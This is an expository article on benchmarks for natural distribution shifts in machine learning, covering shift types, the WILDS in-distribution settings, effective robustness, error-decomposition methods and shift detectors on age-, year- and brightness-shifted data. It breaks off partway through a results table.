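# Benchmarks for evaluating deployed machine-learning systems under natural shifts in age, time and imaging conditions

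## Natural shifts in age, time and imaging, and how they differ from synthetic corruptions

A machine-learning model learns a task from examples, and its developers usually test it on other examples from the same collection. This test is informative only if the model's later inputs resemble that collection, and often they do not. Patients may be younger, people may write differently than they did ten years ago, or a laboratory may replace its scanner. *Distribution shift* is any such difference between a model's training data and the data on which people test or use it. Researchers measure its effects with benchmarks, which combine training data, test data and a set scoring method. Some of the shifts in these benchmarks are natural, meaning that experimenters did not create them, including changes in the age of the people in the data, changes over time, and changes in how a device makes an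 image.

The first natural shift is in age. Most large collections of chest X-rays come from adults, so a hospital that wants automated reading for children may have to use a model trained only on adults. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, trained eight image models on adult X-rays and tested them on both groups. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without, the strongest models scored the one with the finding higher about 92% of the time for adults and about 78% for children. All eight models did worse on children, by at least ten percentage points.

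*Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) tests shifts over time by training models to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, then scoring them on reviews from later years. Recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, had the lowest error on reviews from their training period, but their error also grew the most on later reviews. Their mean squared error, weighted so that rare ratings count as much as common ones, rose by as much as 0.128, to about 0.82.

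The imaging case comes from pathology, where scanners turn glass slides of tissue into digital images. The dataset *SCORPION* (2025) contains 48 slides, each scanned on five different machines, so each of its 480 tissue regions has five images of the same cells. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that the outputs of foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks) vary with the scanner, even though these models should be among the least affected. On the SCORPION images, a correction that Hou and Huang (2026) learned from paired scans in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* closed only 16 to 39% of the distance between a model's representations of the same tissue scanned on two machines.

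### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $X$ for the input (an image, a review) and $Y$ for the label (a diagnosis, a rating). Training examples follow a joint distribution $P_{\text{tr}}(X,Y)$ and test examples follow $P_{\text{te}}(X,Y)$. Test data are in-distribution when the two are equal and out-of-distribution when they differ. Either joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways,

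$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y),$$

and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves and which stays put.

*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that leaves the link from input to label intact:

$$P_{\text{tr}}(X)\neq P_{\text{te}}(X),\qquad P_{\text{tr}}(Y\mid X)=P_{\text{te}}(Y\mid X).$$

Age, time and imaging conditions can all change the data a system receives. A child's chest has different proportions from an adult's. Amazon book reviews became shorter and fuller of adjectives after 2005, but no harder for a person to judge (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021, *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection*). A new scanner changes the colour and sharpness of tissue in an image, even when the tissue itself is the same.

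*Label shift*, or prevalence shift in medical papers, is a change in how common each label is, while the examples of any one label look as they did before:

$$P_{\text{tr}}(Y)\neq P_{\text{te}}(Y),\qquad P_{\text{tr}}(X\mid Y)=P_{\text{te}}(X\mid Y).$$

A disease may be rarer among a clinic's children than among its adults. Customers may give more five-star ratings in one year than in another. If a laboratory moves its scanner from a screening programme to a cancer ward, the share of slides with tumours rises even though the optics are unchanged.

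*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between inputs and labels, $P_{\text{tr}}(Y\mid X)\neq P_{\text{te}}(Y\mid X)$, so the same input now gets a different label. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026) gives the examples of "sick" and "fire", slang words that can change from complaint to praise. Age can have a similar effect, since a broad shadow on an X-ray may be the thymus gland in an infant but would suggest a mass in an adult. Two hospitals may also grade the same image on slightly different scales, which Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) call annotation shift in *Causality matters in medical imaging*.

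Label shift usually moves $P(Y\mid X)$ as well, even when nothing about the disease has changed. Suppose a certain opacity appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and on 10% of those without. In a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, Bayes' rule gives a patient with the opacity a probability of

$$\frac{0.8\times 0.5}{0.8\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}\approx 89\%.$$

In a clinic where one patient in ten has it, the same opacity means a probability of $0.08/(0.08+0.09)\approx 47\%$. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the same point in general terms. The literature is not consistent about how label shift is defined. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) define it with $P(Y\mid X)$ fixed, but $P(Y\mid X)$ differs between the two clinics.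 Their experiments resample the test set by label, which holds $P(X\mid Y)$ fixed, as the usual definition requires.

A deeper difficulty in telling covariate shift from concept shift is that training data determine $P(Y\mid X)$ only for the kinds of input they contain. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows in a lemma that if some test inputs fall where the training distribution has zero probability, the average of the training conditional over the test inputs is arbitrary. If a newborn's X-ray is unlike any adult's, adult data alone therefore cannot show whether the relation between image and diagnosis has changed, because they do not determine that relation for such an image.

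### How younger patients cause all three shifts

Real changes seldom fit only one definition of shift. Inácio and colleagues note that children differ from adults in anatomy, in disease prevalence and in how several findings appear on an X-ray. Moving from adult to child patients therefore changes the inputs, the class frequencies and the relation between image and diagnosis.

The adult and children's datasets also use different labeling rules. In the adult training set, a disease counts as present if any of three radiologists reported it, whereas a single radiologist labeled each child's image. The same image could therefore get different labels under the two rules. *PediCXR* (2022), which introduced the children's dataset, adds that radiologists reading children's X-rays agree poorly with each other and even with their own earlier readings.

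Castro and colleagues separate such cases by adding a third variable, $Z$, for the patient's true anatomy, which cannot be observed directly and which the image measures imperfectly. A change in $P(Z)$ is population shift, a change in $P(Z\mid Y)$ (the disease appears differently in the body) is manifestation shift, and a change in $P(X\mid Z)$ is acquisition shift. Their example is a tumour-outlining model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a powerful research scanner and then moved to ordinary clinical machines. The weaker scanners change image quality, while the new age mix changes brain size and appearance and how often each type of tumour occurs.

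The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If only the class frequencies have changed and the new frequencies are known, reweighting the training examples can correct for the shift. If the annotators follow a different rule, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution short of recalibrating the labels or annotating again. A drop in score alone, such as the one from 92% to 78%, is not enough to identify which of these happened.

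Holzinger and Colletti remark that the types of drift rarely occur in isolation. In online reviews, for example, vocabulary, the mix of ratings and the meaning of words can all change together over time.

### Natural and synthetic shifts

None of these definitions depends on where a shift came from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) add that distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a shift *natural* if the test set consists only of unmodified images, and *synthetic* if someone altered existing images to test robustness, for instance by adding noise, blur or artificial fog. The same rule applies to text.

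Synthetic shifts suit controlled experiments because an experimenter can define them exactly, apply them to any image and vary one thing at a time. To estimate how a system will perform in use, natural shifts are helpful because they contain the mixture of changes that other people, dates and devices actually bring. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, so tests on one kind cannot simply replace tests on the other.

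A dataset labelled as a natural shift may be synthetic. Park and colleagues built three test collections under the heading of natural shifts. By the rule above, their faces sorted by age and reviews sorted by year are natural, but their hand X-rays are synthetic, because the experimenters multiplied the brightness of ordinary images by factors between 0 and 4.5. Hospital machines do produce brighter and darker images, but the alteration imitates only the brightness and not any other changes that might come with it.

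A test set of unmodified images can still be unrepresentative, because experimenters may choose how often each kind of image appears. Taori and colleagues count ImageNet-A among their natural shifts, though its makers chose its unmodified photographs because one particular network had misclassified them. Roschewitz and colleagues use real mammograms but set the share from each scanner themselves. The size of a performance drop on such a set therefore does not predict the drop at any particular hospital or website.

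### Unseen domains and changed proportions

Many datasets fall into groups, or domains: one per hospital, scanner, year or age band. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, describe training and test data as two mixtures of such domains,

$$P^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d,\qquad P^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution within domain $d$ and $q_d$ is that domain's share. If the test domains have no share in the training data, the task is *domain generalization*: the model must work on a group it has no examples of. If every test domain was present in training and only the shares differ, the change is a *subpopulation shift*.

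A model trained only on adults faces an unseen domain when it receives a child's X-ray. If 3% of the training images had shown children, deployment at a children's hospital would instead be a subpopulation shift, and the developers would have had some children's images for training and testing. A new scanner can cause either kind of shift, depending on whether its images were in the training data. Future years are always an unseen domain because nobody can collect their data in advance. Koh and colleagues also include hybrids, such as a satellite-image task that combines later years absent from training with world regions that are unequally represented in it.

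Koh and colleagues typically measure average error on the test distribution for unseen domains. For subpopulation shifts, they usually measure the highest error across the groups, because a model with low average error can still fail on a small group.

### What the scores measure

*Accuracy* is the share of answers that are right, and it depends on how common each label is. In the pneumonia example, a crude classifier could call "pneumonia" whenever the opacity is present. It would be right for 80% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones, so its accuracy would be 85% in the clinic where half the patients are sick and 89% in the clinic where one in ten is. Accuracy is higher in the second clinic, even though more than half of the classifier's positive calls there are wrong.

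*AUROC* removes that dependence. It is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half, so random guessing gives 50%. The opacity rule has an AUROC of 85% in both clinics. For tasks with several labels, researchers often take the unweighted average of the labels' AUROCs, called macro-AUROC. The 92% and 78% reported by Inácio and colleagues are macro-AUROCs.

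AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* that adding one constant to all of a model's raw scores for a disease leaves AUROC unchanged. Doing so still changes the predicted probabilities, and can change the number of patients above a fixed decision threshold.

*Calibration* measures this. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 70% chance of pneumonia, about 70% have pneumonia. A model that learned its probabilities in the first clinic would still assign an 89% chance of pneumonia to patients with the opacity in the second, where the correct figure is 47%, and its AUROC would not reveal the error.

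A *worst-group score* is the lowest result when any of these measures is computed separately for each group. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reaches 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, so its worst-region accuracy is 32.8%. Worst-group scores are unstable when a group has few cases, and Inácio and colleagues warn of this for findings that few of the children have.

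### Performance under shift and detection of shift

All of these scores need labels for the shifted data, and after deployment labels are often slow, expensive or absent. A test suite can therefore test *shift detection* instead, which is whether the shift can be noticed from the inputs or the model's outputs alone. Park and colleagues study whether a single input, such as a face or a review, is unlike the training data. Roschewitz and colleagues, like Badea and colleagues, compare whole batches.

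A detectable shift is not necessarily harmful. Badea and colleagues showed this in an artificial experiment on two chest X-ray classifiers. They shifted the classifiers' internal representations of images in directions that the last layer ignores, so the outputs stayed the same to about thirteen decimal places. A monitor on the representations detected a shift in all six trials, while a monitor on the outputs detected none. When they altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blur and rotation, the alarm rates were 97% for the representation monitor and 52% for the output monitor.

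Monitoring only a model's outputs can miss changes in imaging conditions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that output monitoring was better for detecting changes in prevalence, but with batches of 250 mammography exams it detected only 25% of the scanner shifts, while all but one of the monitors based on image features detected at least 80%. A steady performance score also does not show that the data have stayed the same. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, which used the arrival of COVID-19 in X-rays as its natural case, concludes that performance monitoring alone is a poor proxy for detecting drift.

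Papers on classification and papers on shift detection both report AUROC, so their scores are easy to confuse. Inácio and colleagues count X-rays with a given finding as positive cases. Park and colleagues count shifted inputs as positive, so an AUROC of 90% would mean that the detector ranks a shifted input above an ordinary one nine times in ten. The classifier may still be labelling both inputs correctly.

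## How to separate the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the test data

A model trained on adults' X-rays may do worse on children's because it wasn't trained on any. It may also do worse because children's X-rays are harder to read, in which case a model trained on them would also do poorly. Adding children's X-rays to the training data would help with the first problem but might do little for the second. The common comparison of an in-distribution (ID) score with an out-of-distribution (OOD) score does not separate these two causes.

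Koh and colleagues faced this problem when they built WILDS. Its datasets cover tasks such as naming the animal in a camera-trap photo, finding tumours in tissue slides, estimating an area's wealth from satellite images, flagging toxic comments and completing code. The team wanted datasets in which the shift itself lowers scores, so they had to estimate how much of each drop the shift caused.

In Koh and colleagues' wheat dataset, models learn to find wheat heads (the spikes that hold the grain) in photos of European fields and are then tested on photos from North America and Australia. Accuracy was 77.1% on held-out European photos and 51.2% on the others, a drop of 25.9 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are hard to tell apart wherever the training photos came from. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model, replacing some European photos with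 half the photos from the test regions, and scored both models on the other half. The second model reached 63.3% and the Europe-trained one 49.6%. By this measure, the shift lowers accuracy by 13.7 points, about half the original drop.

The balance between shift and difficulty varies from field to field. In three photo sessions at a Kansas site, the second model scored about 73% and the Europe-trained model 49 to 53%, so those photos were mostly unfamiliar to the Europe-trained model rather than hard. In two sessions in Arizona, even the second model scored only 49% and 35%, because the photos had strong contrast and leaves hid some of the heads.

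Sometimes the difficulty of the test data explains the entire difference in scores. Koh and colleagues also examined records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Scores differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training a model on the groups with the worst scores did not narrow the differences. A lack of data was not the cause either, since the worst-scoring groups, Black and Hispanic pedestrians, made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suggest that the data were noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing.

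Label noise limits the accuracy of every model. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* allows for this noise by treating the label as random even when the input is known. If the recorded label is effectively a coin toss for one X-ray in five, no model's expected accuracy can exceed 90%, however many X-rays it trains on.

### A worked test-to-test comparison

Suppose a model trained on adults scores 92% on adults and 80% on children, and a model trained on children scores 86% on children. (These numbers are invented.) Write $A(s\to t)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on group $s$ and tested on group $t$, with $a$ for adults and $c$ for children. The drop then splits into two parts:

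$$\underbrace{A(a\to a)-A(a\to c)}_{92-80\,=\,12}=\underbrace{A(a\to a)-A(c\to c)}_{92-86\,=\,6}+\underbrace{A(c\to c)-A(a\to c)}_{86-80\,=\,6}.$$

Part of the drop in performance comes from the difficulty of the test data. Even a model trained on children scores six points lower on children than a model trained on adults scores on adults. The rest is the effect of the shift, which a *test-to-test comparison* measures by evaluating two models on the same target test, one trained elsewhere and one trained on the target data.

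This reading holds only if the two training sets match in size and quality. If the children's training set were a tenth as large, the child-trained model might reach only 82%. We would then attribute two points to the shift and ten to difficulty, although the test X-rays had not changed. Poorer labels in the children's training set would have the same effect. Since most hospitals have far fewer images of children than of adults, a test-to-test comparison that ignores this difference will tend to make the shift look too small.

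### The five in-distribution settings in WILDS

Koh and colleagues describe five ways to obtain the ID score. Scores in the table are percentages, though the measure differs between datasets.

| Setting | Training data for the ID score | Test data for the ID score | Example | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Target | Target | None in WILDS | – | – |
| Mixed-to-test | Original and target | Target | Cell images | 39.8 | 29.9 |
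| Train-to-train | Original | Original | Camera traps | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Average | Original | All groups together | Toxic comments | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Random split | Shuffled pool | Shuffled pool | Molecules | 34.4 | 27.2 |

The test-to-test setting separates the effect of a shift from the difficulty of the test data most cleanly, but it also needs the most labelled data. It requires a target training set as large as the original one, plus a separate target test set. Koh and colleagues could not use it for any of their ten datasets because the original training domains held most of the data.

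The *mixed-to-test* comparison, which Koh and colleagues used for wheat, needs less target data. Some target data replace part of the original training set, keeping its size roughly constant, and the original and mixed models are evaluated on the same target test set. The mixed model has to fit two distributions at once, so it may score lower than a model trained only on target data, which would make the effect of the shift look too small. The comparison does show whether one model can handle both distributions. For a dataset on where proteins bind to DNA, Koh and colleagues could not train a model that worked for all cell types even with examples of each, so they left the dataset out.

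Mixing can also inflate the ID score. In the cell-image dataset, a model must identify which of more than a thousand genetic treatments a sample of cells received, and the domains are batches of experiments. For the mixed-to-test score, one of the two photos of each test sample went into the training set and the other stayed in the test set. The ID score of 39.8% therefore measures performance on samples the model has partly seen, not on new samples from a familiar batch.

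The usual comparison, *train-to-train*, tests one model on both held-out data from the original distribution and the shifted data. It needs no target data for training. But the two test sets may differ in difficulty, which can make the measured drop too large or too small. For the wheat photos, the drop was almost twice as large as with mixed-to-test. For the cell images, it was 6.0 points, compared with 9.9 for mixed-to-test, because the in-distribution test set for train-to-train contained slightly more of a cell type on which the models did badly.

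The two test sets are more likely to be equally hard if there are many domains and they are split at random. The 323 camera traps meet both conditions, so Koh and colleagues relied on the train-to-train comparison there. A random split can still leave differences. The same models scored 37.4 on one group of 32 unseen cameras and 31.0 on another group of 48, partly because the mix of animals and empty photos was different. A gap of 16 points is large compared with this 6.4-point difference, but chance variation between groups of cameras could explain a gap of five.

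For subpopulation shifts, the *average* setting compares the worst group's score with the average over everyone, which serves as the ID score. This setting is practical because small groups rarely have enough examples to train their own model. However, it assumes that the groups are equally hard. Small groups can also score low by chance. For Amazon reviews, the OOD score is the accuracy for the user at the tenth percentile, which is 53.8%, compared with an average of 71.9%. If every user had a true accuracy of 72% and contributed 50 reviews, chance alone would put the tenth percentile at about 64%.

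A *random split* pools all the data, shuffles them and divides them again. For the molecules, whose domains are scaffolds (the core structure of a molecule), this raised the score from 27.2 to 34.4. The shuffled test set mixes original and target data, so it does not hold difficulty fixed. Koh and colleagues expect the 7.2-point difference to underestimate the shift's effect, if anything, because many molecules in the shuffled test set also had scaffolds absent from training.

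### Effective and relative robustness

All of these settings measure the drop for one kind of model. The size of the drop can be misleading when used to compare models. A model that guessed at random on both test sets would have no drop. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model whose accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model loses 14 points and the first only 5, but someone who cares only about accuracy on the shifted images should still choose the second.

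Ranking models by shifted accuracy alone has a different fault, because a generally better model will usually come out ahead even if nothing about it is specific to the shift. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. If $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one, its *effective robustness* is

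$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is $x$.

To find $\beta$, Taori and colleagues took 78 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without extra data or any technique meant to improve robustness. They scored every model on both test sets and converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On this scale, a rise from 96% to 98% counts for about as much as a rise from 98% to 99%, because both halve the errors. They then fitted a straight line to the 78 points. Converted back to the original scale, this line is the curve $\beta$.

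Suppose the curve predicts 69% accuracy on the shifted images for a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, and 83% for a model with 90%. The first model in the example then has an effective robustness of $75-69=+6$ points, and the second has $76-83=-7$ points. The first model is more robust than its ordinary accuracy suggests and the second is less robust, but the second is still one point more accurate on the shifted images.

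Effective robustness does not measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from difficulty. If the new images are harder for every model, the whole curve $\beta$ is lower and each model's $\rho$ can stay the same. Taori and colleagues addressed difficulty separately by using natural test sets in which people had checked the labels. They also cite an experiment in which people did about as well on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set as on the original. This result makes intrinsic difficulty a less likely cause of the models' drop, though people and models may find different photographs hard. Human scores are a useful check when there is too little target data to train a second model.

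A technique can raise effective robustness and still be useless, if it lowers ordinary accuracy by enough. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, *relative robustness*. If $f'$ is the model that results from applying a technique to model $f$, then

$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

Relative robustness is the gain or loss in accuracy on the shifted data compared with the untreated network. For adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny alterations chosen to fool it, relative robustness was negative even though effective robustness was positive. Taori and colleagues tested adversarially trained versions of one common network, ResNet-50, on short runs of similar video frames, counting a run as correct only if the model classified every frame correctly. Effective robustness averaged +4.3 points and relative robustness −8.5 points. The adversarially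 trained models did better on the shifted data than other models with equally low ordinary accuracy, but worse than the untreated ResNet-50.

### How the choice of model changes the gap

Training involves settings that the training data do not determine, such as the size of each learning step and when to stop. Developers try several values and keep the model that scores best on a validation set. That set may be ID or OOD, and the choice affects the measured gap.

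Suppose one candidate model has 94% in-distribution (ID) and 76% out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and another has 91% and 80%. Under the same shift, selecting a model on ID validation data would lead to the first and a reported gap of 18 points, while selecting on OOD validation data that resembles the test data would lead to the second and a gap of 11.

WILDS mostly supplies OOD validation sets whose domains appear in neither the training nor the test data, for example a third group of cameras. Koh and colleagues repeated the selection with ID validation sets on six datasets. The gap widened from 16.0 to 17.4 points for camera traps and from 24.6 to 26.1 for satellite images of land use, but by no more than 0.2 for reviews and computer code. It grew most for the tumour dataset, Camelyon17, from 22.9 to 32.9. Koh and colleagues note that the ID scores in their main results, and therefore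 the gaps, are slightly too low because they used OOD validation for both scores.

Selecting models on ID validation data sometimes gives higher OOD scores than selecting them on OOD validation data. Koh and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found this on DomainBed, a collection of datasets with fewer and more dissimilar domains, such as cartoons and photographs. OOD validation data helps only if its shift resembles the one in the test data, and it may not when there are only a few, very different domains.

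The gap between ID and OOD accuracy also depends on when training stops. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) tracked both scores while a pretrained model learned a new task from clip art and photographs. OOD accuracy improved at first and then levelled off below ID accuracy, and both fell slightly late in training. If ID accuracy keeps rising after OOD accuracy levels off, further training widens the gap even though the model gets no worse on the shifted data.

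The right validation set depends on what the benchmark is meant to estimate. Choosing an adult-trained model by its performance on adult images estimates the performance a hospital would get on children from developers who had no children's images. If the model is chosen using a few labelled children's images, the benchmark estimates what the hospital could get by testing candidate models itself. In either case, the selection must not use the final test images, or the OOD score will be too high.

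### Splitting a drop into inputs and labels

When a shift lowers a model's score, the cause may be a change in the inputs or a change in their relation to the labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes a method called DISDE to distinguish the two. It requires one trained model and labelled samples from the training and target populations, but the target sample doesn't have to be large enough to train a new model.

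The method compares labels only on inputs that occur in both populations. Take an invented X-ray model whose training data contain adults and some teenagers, while a children's hospital sees teenagers and young children:

| | Adults | Teenagers | Young children | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training population | 80% | 20% | 0% | |
| Error in training population | 5% | 10% | – | 6% |
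| Share of hospital population | 0% | 40% | 60% | |
| Error in hospital population | – | 16% | 26% | 22% |

The error rises by 16 points, from 6% on the training population to 22% at the hospital. Only teenagers appear in both populations, so the comparison goes through them in three steps. First, the error rises from 6% on the whole training population to 10% on its teenagers, because their images are harder to classify, even though the training data covered this age group. Second, it rises from 10% on these teenagers to 16% on teenagers at the hospital, because the relation between image and label has changed, perhaps because the hospital's radiologists follow a different rule. Third, it rises from 16% to 22% when the hospital's young children are added, because the training data included no children of that age.

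Real images are not sorted into such clear groups, so Cai and colleagues estimate the shared group by training a second classifier to predict, from the input alone, which population an example came from. When the samples are of equal size, they weight each training example in proportion to the probability that it came from the target population, and each target example in proportion to the probability that it came from the training population. A correction handles samples of unequal size. An adult, whom the classifier can place with certainty, gets a weight of zero, while teenagers keep a positive weight. The original model's weighted errors give the two middle figures, 10% and 16% in the example.

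In symbols, let $P$ be the training population, $Q$ the target and $S$ the shared one, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected error on input $x$ under the labels of $P$ and $Q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

Cai and colleagues tried the method on US census records, where the task was to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what caused each drop in accuracy. A model trained on data from West Virginia, without education as an input, had an accuracy of 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method correctly attributed most of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. That term, the second of the three, was 6.3 points, while the first and third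 were 0.8 and 1.4. Adding education to the inputs raised the accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

Another model, trained only on people aged 25 or under, lost 17.4 points of accuracy when tested on the general population. The third term, inputs missing from training, accounted for 17.2 of those points. When the training set included older people but overrepresented young ones, the first term rose from 0.2 to 2.0 points and the third fell to 5.2. Giving the older people in that set more weight then raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

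The third term does not separate unfamiliar inputs from hard ones. Young people's employment is easier to predict because most of them are still in school, so some of the 17 points would remain even for a model trained on every age. How many would remain depends on how good that second model is, as in the invented comparison of adults and children, and is unclear even from the paper's own results. A new model trained on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%, which would attribute about 7 of the 17 points to the shift. The reweighted model reached 80% on the general population, which would attribute about 14 points to the shift.

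DISDE can also show why a remedy fails. One popular technique, DANN, trains a network to produce similar features for the training and target data. On the WILDS satellite images, it reduced the two terms for inputs from 2.8 to 0.3 points and from 4.6 to 1.5 points. But the term for labels rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the total drop hardly changed. The network had matched the features of the two datasets by giving similar features to images with different labels.

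The method needs some overlap between the populations, which adults and newborns may not have. It works only for errors averaged over single examples, which excludes worst-group scores and AUROC, a measure based on pairs of examples. It also needs target labels. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), which studies covariate and label shift occurring together, stresses that when these labels are missing, one can infer nothing useful about them without assuming something about the type of shift.

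Other methods divide the drop differently. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reweights cases so that two patient groups have the same class balance, and attributes the remaining difference in score to how well the model works for each group. In *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), Zhang, Singh and colleagues address the fact that the division can depend on which change comes first. Suppose new inputs alone lower the score by 4 points, new labelling alone lowers it by 6, and both together lower it by 16. The inputs account for 4 points if they change first and 10 if they change second. Zhang and colleagues use the average over all orders, called the Shapley value, which here attributes 7 points to the inputs and 9 to the labelling.

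An average drop can also hide a much larger one in part of the population. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) test whether any sizeable subgroup suffers an unacceptable loss from changed inputs or changed outcomes, and then which variables could explain it. They applied the test to a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions, after moving it from an academic hospital to one serving mainly disadvantaged patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points overall but by 15.4 in a subgroup containing 42% of the new patients. The test identified the number of emergency visits as the leading explanation for both kinds of change. Singh and colleagues then found that the two hospitals had extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected it, the test no longer found a significant subgroup loss from changed inputs.

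## Datasets split by age, year and brightness: the natural attribute-based shift benchmark

Shift detection needs no labels for new data, so an operator can use it after deployment to find unusual inputs and pass them to a person. Park and colleagues built a benchmark in 2021 to test how well existing methods detect shift in individual inputs. It covers what they call *natural attribute-based shift*, in which one attribute of the data, such as age or year, moves away from its training value while the set of possible labels stays the same.

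Most earlier tests of detectors used unrelated images as the shifted data. For example, a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles might have to recognise that a picture of a house number was out of place. Park and colleagues expected their task to be harder because a ten-year-old's face and a 26-year-old's have much more in common than those images do.

### The three datasets

| | Faces | Book reviews | Hand X-rays |
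|---|---|---|---|
| Source | UTKFace | Amazon | RSNA Bone Age |
| Prediction task | Sex | Positive or negative opinion | Sex |
| In-distribution data | 1,282 photos of people aged 26 | 24,000 reviews from 2005 | 3,000 unmodified images |
| Shifted groups | Ages 25 down to 1 | Years 2006 to 2014 | Brightness factors from 0 to 4.5 |
| Network | ResNet18 | Four-layer Transformer | ResNet18 |
| Accuracy without shift | 94.6% | 85.3% | 93.0% |

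For the faces, Park and colleagues merged neighbouring ages until each group had at least 200 photos, which gave 15 groups. All of them are younger than the training group, so the benchmark does not test models on older faces. Each later year of reviews has 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative examples, and each brightness level has X-rays of 200 boys and 200 girls. These fixed proportions rule out label shift in the reviews and X-rays. The X-rays come only from children aged 10 to 12, so age cannot explain much of a difference between brightness levels.

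### How the detectors score an input

Each detector gives an input a score that should be high if the input resembles the training data and low if it has shifted. The simplest one uses the classifier's confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits $z^{(1)},\dots,z^{(C)}$ into probabilities. *Maximum softmax probability* (MSP) is the largest of them:

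$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c\frac{\exp(z^{(c)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z^{(j)})}.$$

A face with logits of 2 for "male" and 0 for "female" gets a score of 0.88. With logits of 0.2 and 0, the score is 0.55, and the detector would treat that face as more likely to have shifted.

*ODIN* also uses confidence but changes the calculation in two ways. It divides all logits by a temperature $T$, which Park and colleagues set to 1,000:

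$$S(x;T)=\max_c\frac{\exp(z^{(c)}/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(z^{(j)}/T)}.$$

It also changes every input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises this score:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log S(x;T)\big).$$

The ODIN score is $S(\tilde{x};T)$, the confidence after this step. Both changes are meant to widen the difference between ordinary and shifted inputs.

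All three tasks in the benchmark have two classes, so ODIN's temperature has no effect on AUROC. With two classes, the score depends only on the difference between the logits, and dividing every difference by 1,000 leaves the inputs in the same order. The division also doesn't change the direction of ODIN's input perturbation. Any advantage of ODIN over MSP here must therefore come from the perturbation.

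The *Mahalanobis detector* measures distance from the training data instead of confidence. It uses the network's features, the numbers in its last hidden layer, which the final layer turns into logits. Write $f(x)$ for the features of input $x$, $\mu_c$ for the average features of training examples in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class. The score is

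$$S_{\text{Mahal}}(x)=\max_c\,-\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big),$$

or minus the squared distance to the nearest class centre. The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ measures distance relative to the usual variation. If a feature has a standard deviation of 2, an input 4 units from the centre gets a squared distance of $(4/2)^2=4$. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the same 4 units count as $(4/0.5)^2=64$.

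The original versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector needed some shifted examples for tuning. Park and colleagues used versions that need none, because an operator may not know which shift to prepare for.

### Detection scores by age, year and brightness

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for telling shifted inputs from unshifted ones, averaged over five training runs. Random guessing gives 50.

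| Shifted group | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 25 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 50.0 |
| Age 21 | 53.8 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| Ages 12–14 | 76.1 | 69.2 | 57.7 |
| Age 1 | 80.7 | 90.7 | 51.2 |
| Year 2006 | 49.6 | 49.6 | 51.5 |
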